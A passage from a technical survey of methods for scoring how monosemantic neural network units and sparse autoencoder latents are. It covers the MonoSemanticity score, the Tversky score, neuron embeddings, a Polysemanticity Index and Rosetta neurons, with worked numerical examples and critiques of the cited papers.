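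The number of latents is another obstacle, since a dictionary of 32,768 latents has about 537 million pairs. If two independent latents are each active on one token in 10,000, they are active together on one token in 100 million, so even a very large sample would contain few examples of the combination.

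## Scoring units by the similarity of the inputs that activate them

A unit can also be scored by how similar the inputs that activate it are, on the assumption that a unit with one meaning responds to similar things. Unlike a PID of two latents, this score doesn't need a target or have to be repeated for every pair.

Suppose one unit fires on 1% of the images in a set, all of which show parrots, and another fires on a random 1%. In a noise-free network, both units carry the same amount of information about the complete input because their entropies are equal. Scoring each unit by how similar its activating images are can distinguish the two, but this requires a measure of similarity between images.

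### The MonoSemanticity score

Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, take similarity from an image encoder, a separate network that turns each image into a vector. The similarity $s_{nm}$ of images $n$ and $m$ is the cosine of the angle between their vectors. They rescale the unit's activations to run from 0 to 1, and the rescaled activation $a_n$ determines how much image $n$ counts:

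$$\mathrm{MS} = \frac{\sum_{n\neq m} a_n a_m s_{nm}}{\sum_{n\neq m} a_n a_m}$$

The paper's printed formula divides by the number of pairs instead of the sum of the weights. With that divisor, a unit that is inactive on most images would always score near zero, yet the paper reports scores of up to 1.00. The text also describes the score as a weighted average, which matches the version above.

Suppose a unit has activations of 1 and 0.8 on two images of parrots and 0.2 on an image of a ruler. The parrot images have a similarity of 0.9 to each other, and the ruler image has a similarity of 0.1 to the first and 0.2 to the second. Each pair's weight is the product of its activations, so the weights are 0.8, 0.2 and 0.16, and the score is (0.72 + 0.02 + 0.032)/1.16 = 0.67. If the unit's activation on the ruler were 1, the score would fall to 0.38.

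Pach and colleagues trained Matryoshka SAEs on CLIP, a model that learned to match images with captions. In a Matryoshka SAE, the first few latents must give a rough reconstruction on their own, and later ones add detail. The table gives average scores for CLIP's last layer with two encoders, DINOv2 and a smaller version of CLIP.

| Encoder | Original neurons | As many latents as neurons | 4 times as many | 64 times as many |
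| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DINOv2 | 0.0135 | 0.16 | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| Smaller CLIP | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.54 |

With DINOv2, the best original neuron scored 0.01 and the best latent in the widest dictionaries scored 1.00. Allowing fewer active latents per image raised the scores but made reconstruction worse. The SAE explained 31% of the variation in the activations with one active latent and 75% with 50 active latents.

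To compare the score with human judgment, Pach and colleagues showed people the 16 images that most activated each of two units and asked which set's images looked more similar and focused on the same thing. Across 1,000 pairs of units, the majority of three answers agreed with the score 79% of the time. Agreement was 56% when the scores differed by less than 0.1 and rose above 90% for the largest differences.

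### Sparse, narrow and mixed units

The large gap between latents and original neurons comes partly from how the score is calculated. Original neurons are rarely inactive, so even after rescaling, a typical image has a weight well above zero. Suppose a neuron has a rescaled activation of 1 on the 1% of images that show parrots and 0.5 on all the others. Pairs of parrot images then make up only 0.04% of the total weight. If each of these pairs had a similarity of 1 and all other pairs averaged 0.0135, the neuron would score 0.0139. If its activation on the other images were 0 instead of 0.5, it would score 1.

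A sparse latent can therefore score far higher than a dense neuron that tracks the same concept. The scores of the original neurons differ by only a few ten-thousandths, so they are of little use for ranking those neurons.

The score also favours narrow features. In an SAE trained on photographs of plants and animals, the average score rose from 0.06 for the three most general latents to 0.24 for the most specialized group. A latent for all birds has a single meaning but usually scores lower than a latent for one species. A latent that fires on only two nearly identical photographs scores close to 1.

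A single average also can't distinguish a mixed unit from a broad one. If a unit responds equally to many parrots and many rulers, with similarities of 0.9 within each group and 0 between them, it scores about 0.45. A unit for one broad category whose members have an average similarity of 0.45 gets the same score.

Pach and colleagues also tested whether latents can control a model's output. They inserted an SAE into LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, and set one latent at a time to a high value. When they asked for a love poem and raised a latent for pencils, the model wrote a poem about pencils. In a larger test, they steered the first 1,000 latents regardless of score, so the result does not show that high-scoring latents control the output better.

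### Similarity without an outside encoder

Scores from different encoders are hard to compare because some encoders place all images close together. Filus and Pokuciński (2026), in *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, measured the average similarity between photographs from 100 classes. It was 0.52 in CLIP, 0.33 in BLIP2 (another vision-language model) and 0.07 in DINOv3. MonoSemanticity scores were also highest in CLIP and lowest in DINOv3.

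Their alternative, the Tversky score, describes each image by the set of SAE latents it activates. For every pair of images that activate the latent in question, it divides the number of active latents they share by the number active in either:

$$\frac{|B_i \cap B_j|}{|B_i \cup B_j|}$$

Here $B_i$ is the set for image $i$. The latent's score is the average over pairs. A latent counts as active when its activation exceeds its own average on the training data.

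For example, suppose a latent for wings is active on three images. The first, a bird in flight, also activates latents for beaks, feathers and sky. The second, a perched bird, also activates latents for beaks, feathers and branches. The two images share three of the five latents active on either, so their similarity is 0.6. The third, an aeroplane, also activates latents for sky, metal and engines. It shares two of six latents with the flying bird (0.33) and one of seven with the perched bird (0.14). The wing latent's score is the mean of these three similarities, 0.36.

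Filus and Pokuciński trained 18 SAEs on each of the three models and compared the two scores latent by latent, using each model as its own encoder for the MonoSemanticity score. The rank correlations were 0.50 to 0.93 for DINOv3, 0.62 to 0.82 for BLIP2 and 0.22 to 0.90 for CLIP. Where the scores disagreed, the Tversky score sometimes fit the top images better. For example, one DINOv3 latent responded to a mixture of animals, textures, boats and food. Its MonoSemanticity score was about 0.3, which is high for that model, but its Tversky score was only 0.05.

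They also trained a classifier on each SAE's latents, switched off the latents most relevant to a class, and measured how far accuracy on that class fell. These are the correlations between an SAE's average score and the drop after removing four latents:

| Model | Tversky | MonoSemanticity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DINOv3 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| CLIP | 0.86 | 0.65 |
| BLIP2 | 0.62 | 0.75 |

The Tversky score did better only for CLIP, and neither score correlated significantly for CLIP when 16 or more latents were removed. These correlations compare whole SAEs, not individual latents. The SAEs also differed in how many latents they allowed to be active, which may explain part of the result, since SAEs with fewer active latents often had both higher Tversky scores and larger drops.

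The number of latents active per image also affects the Tversky score. Any two compared images share at least the latent being scored, so if each image activates exactly 10 latents, the lowest possible score is 1/19, or 0.053. With 64 active latents each, it is 1/127, or 0.008.

The Tversky score of a latent also depends on the other latents in the dictionary. A latent for the colour red may fire on roses, fire engines and flags, which have little else in common, so it would score low despite having one meaning. If the SAE had a second copy of the wing latent, the two birds would share four of six latents instead of three of five, and the wing latent's score would rise.

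### Splitting a unit's inputs into groups

Clustering can separate a mixed unit from a broad one. Foote (2024), in *Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings*, does this for language models with a representation specific to each neuron. If $h$ is the vector that the neuron receives and $w$ its input weights, the neuron embedding is the product of the two, entry by entry:

$$e = h \odot w$$

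The entries of $e$ sum to the neuron's input before its activation function, apart from any constant bias. The embedding therefore shows which parts of the input made the neuron fire. For example, suppose the weights are (1, 1, 0) and two texts produce the vectors (3, 0, 5) and (0, 3, 5), which activate the neuron equally. The vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.74, mainly because of the third entry, which has a weight of 0. Their neuron embeddings, (3, 0, 0) and (0, 3, 0), have a similarity of 0 because a different entry activates the neuron in each text.

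Foote ran 10,000 texts through GPT2-small and, for each neuron, collected up to 100 examples that activated it to at least 75% of its maximum. Clustering these examples split one neuron's responses into six groups. In another neuron, examples of a common behaviour outnumbered those of a rare one by almost 50 to 1, so a reader of the top examples could easily miss the rare behaviour.

As a baseline, Foote clustered the vectors $h$ without multiplying them by the weights. Compared with this baseline, neuron embeddings reduced the typical distance within clusters from 0.31 to 0.21 and increased the distance between clusters from 0.63 to 0.73. Tighter clusters are easier to separate, but they may not match the features the network uses.

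The similarity score also depends on the choice of axes. If we rotate the first two coordinates of the example by 45 degrees, together with the weights, the neuron's activation stays the same for every input, but both texts now have the neuron embedding (3, 0, 0) and their similarity rises from 0 to 1. Foote also acknowledges that the method misses features that appear only when several neurons are considered together.

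The Polysemanticity Index takes clustering further. Gupta and Kumar (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, applied it to ResNet-50, an image classifier. For each unit, they took the 50 image patches with the highest activations, encoded them with CLIP and sorted them into two to five clusters. The index multiplies three scores:

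- how well separated the clusters are
- how closely the clusters match the images' class labels, measured by normalized mutual information
- how clearly CLIP prefers one of 1,602 text descriptions for each cluster

Each score is first compared with 20 values from a null model and converted to a scale on which 0.5 means chance. A unit at chance on all three scores has an index of 0.125. A high index indicates several distinct, nameable groups, so it is evidence of polysemanticity. Unlike the other similarity scores, the index requires both class labels and a list of descriptions.

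Gupta and Kumar report that the index separated real units in the last group of layers from null data with an AUROC of 0.987, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. One sentence in the paper gives 0.599, which conflicts with its table and introduction. The null model for cluster separation is a problem because it rotates all the patch vectors together. This preserves every distance between them, so the separation score should not change, but the paper reports a perfect AUROC for this component. The code may not match this description, or the difference may come from random variation in the clustering.

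The rankings are also unstable. Using 40 patches instead of 50 gave a rank correlation of about 0.42 with the original ranking. Changing the text encoder gave a correlation of 0.21 for the description score.

For each of ten high-scoring units, Gupta and Kumar replaced the patch that activated the unit most strongly in an image. A patch from the same cluster raised activation by 0.15 of the unit's typical range. Patches from another of the unit's clusters lowered it, as did patches chosen for unrelated units. These results support a difference between the clusters, but the drop with patches from another cluster is surprising for a polysemantic unit, because the patches in both clusters activated it strongly. The surrounding image may also affect activation.

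### Selectivity and model size

Scoring each unit makes it possible to compare whole populations. Dravid and colleagues did this for the neurons they had matched across models, which they call Rosetta neurons. Two neurons from different models match if each is the neuron in its model whose activations are most similar to the other's. The JavaScript neuron is a Rosetta neuron.

The number of Rosetta neurons grew roughly as a power of the total number of neurons, with an exponent between 0.5 and 0.7. With an exponent of 0.6, a model with ten times as many neurons has about four times as many Rosetta neurons, so their share falls by about 60%. The language models ranged from about 100 million to 30 billion parameters, and the vision models from 80 million to 5 billion. Untrained networks had few Rosetta neurons and showed no such trend.

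For language models, Dravid and colleagues scored each neuron using its output weights. The score is the excess kurtosis of the matches between those weights and the model's tokens, which is zero if the matches follow a bell curve and high if a few tokens stand out. Average kurtosis rose with model size for Rosetta neurons but stayed near zero for other neurons.

For vision models, GPT-5.4 classified each neuron by whether the 20 images that most activated it shared one visual feature. The share of neurons that passed this test rose with model size among Rosetta neurons and fell among the others. As a check on the method, GPT-5.4 predicted which of ten new images would activate a neuron and was right 79% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Showing it more images lowered the share of neurons that passed, but the gap between Rosetta neurons and the others remained.

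Switching off 2,672 Rosetta neurons in Pythia-160M, which has 36,864 neurons, harmed the model's predictions much more than switching off the same number of other neurons from the same layers.

Matching should produce some difference in selectivity by itself, because a neuron with an unusual mixture of features is unlikely to have a close match elsewhere. The growth of this difference with model size is more informative. The pattern is not universal, since the number of Rosetta neurons did not rise steadily in DINOv3. Dravid and colleagues also warn that whether a neuron has one meaning depends on how finely we divide features. A neuron that responds to cats and dogs has one meaning if we treat "mammal" as the feature, but two if we treat each species as a separate feature.

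### A selectivity score with a list of concepts

When labels are available, the list of concepts determines the level of detail. *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (Knauer and Rodner, 2026) looked for neurons devoted to a single diagnosis in TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables. The data came from emergency department visits, and the concepts were diagnostic codes.

They estimated the mutual information between each neuron and each code, then ranked the 2,304 neurons for every code. If a fraction $p$ of neurons have at least as much information about a code as the neuron in question, its surprisal for that code is $-\ln p$. Its selectivity for code $j$ is that surprisal as a share of its total over all codes:

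$$\text{selectivity}_j = \frac{-\ln p_j}{\sum_c -\ln p_c}$$

The highest selectivity was 0.73, for a neuron associated with congenital malformations in the task of predicting transfer to intensive care. The most selective and informative neuron was statistically significant in two of the four prediction tasks.

These values depend heavily on the length of the list. Knauer and Rodner had diagnostic codes at three levels of detail, with 24, 1,239 and 5,684 codes. The average surprisal would be 1 if neurons ranked at random. A neuron with a surprisal of 6.13 for one code, the same as the malformation neuron, and 1 for every other code would have a selectivity of 0.21 with 24 codes, 0.005 with 1,239 and 0.001 with 5,684.

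The score can also only link neurons to codes on the list. The inputs with the most information about the malformation neuron's activation were previous intensive care admissions, heart rate and hypothyroidism. The neuron might track general severity of illness, but the list had no code for that. Rank also does not measure how much a neuron encodes, since a neuron can rank first for a code while carrying very little information about it.

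### How label-free are similarity scores?

Like a list of concepts, a similarity measure can favor some distinctions over others. CLIP learned from captions, so its vectors reflect distinctions that people describe in words. DINOv2 learned without labels, but its vectors also represent some differences between images as large and others as small.

Suppose a unit detects a faint watermark in the corner of photographs, but the encoder's embeddings don't reflect watermarks. The images that activate the unit will have unrelated embeddings, so the unit will score no better than one that fires at random. A unit that mixes two features can also score too high if the encoder places those features close together. Agreement with human judges doesn't rule out either error, because people may overlook the same watermark.

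A unit's score also depends on which images are used. Pach and colleagues used ImageNet, which people assembled by category. It contains many similar images that activate a unit for one of those categories, but it may contain none that activate a unit for something rare.

Alfasi, Rzezak and Schechter (2026), in *Monosemanticity in Recommender Systems*, measured similarity using the model they were studying instead of an outside encoder. Their recommender represents each fashion product by 20 numbers learned from customers' ratings, and they trained an SAE with 50 latents on these numbers. They scored each latent by the similarity of the products that activate it, and had a language model name each latent from the categories of its top products.

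The scores ranged from about 0.075 to 0.201. Latent 3 scored only 0.076, although its top products were consistently labeled women's apparel. Those products were far apart in the recommender's space. That space reflects who buys what, and two items of women's clothing can appeal to different customers.

Neither result disproves the other. The label may identify a real feature that the similarity measure misses, or the label may be too broad. Women's products made up 53% of the recommendations, so a "women's apparel" label is weaker evidence of a special role than a label for a rare category would be. When Alfasi and colleagues increased the activity of latent 3 and five similarly labeled latents by 50%, the share of women's products rose to 54%, and when they halved the activity, the share fell to 52%. They changed all six latents together, so the test did not isolate the effect of latent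 3.

### Individual verdicts and shared information

The main advantage of similarity scores over a PID is that they give a verdict on one unit at a time. Pach and colleagues' widest dictionaries had up to 65,536 latents, which would form more than two billion pairs. The MonoSemanticity score doesn't even require a comparison of every pair of images. If $u_n$ is the vector for image $n$, scaled to length 1, then

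$$\sum_{n\neq m} a_n a_m s_{nm} = \Big\lVert \sum_n a_n u_n \Big\rVert^2 - \sum_n a_n^2$$

so one pass through the images is enough for each unit.

But the scores don't measure how units share information. Two identical parrot latents get the same high MonoSemanticity score, which doesn't show that either could replace the other. If an SAE splits a parrot latent into one for red parrots and one for green parrots, both may score higher than the original, even though an observer now needs both to rule out a parrot. And if parrots appear exactly when one of two units fires without the other, the pair identifies parrots perfectly, but each unit may score poorly because it fires on a mixture of images.

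A PID with parrots as the target could distinguish these cases. Without labels, one could cluster the inputs by similarity and use the cluster as the target, as Chechik and colleagues did with sounds. The atoms would then describe how units share information about the clusters, but the target would still lack any feature that the similarity measure does not capture.
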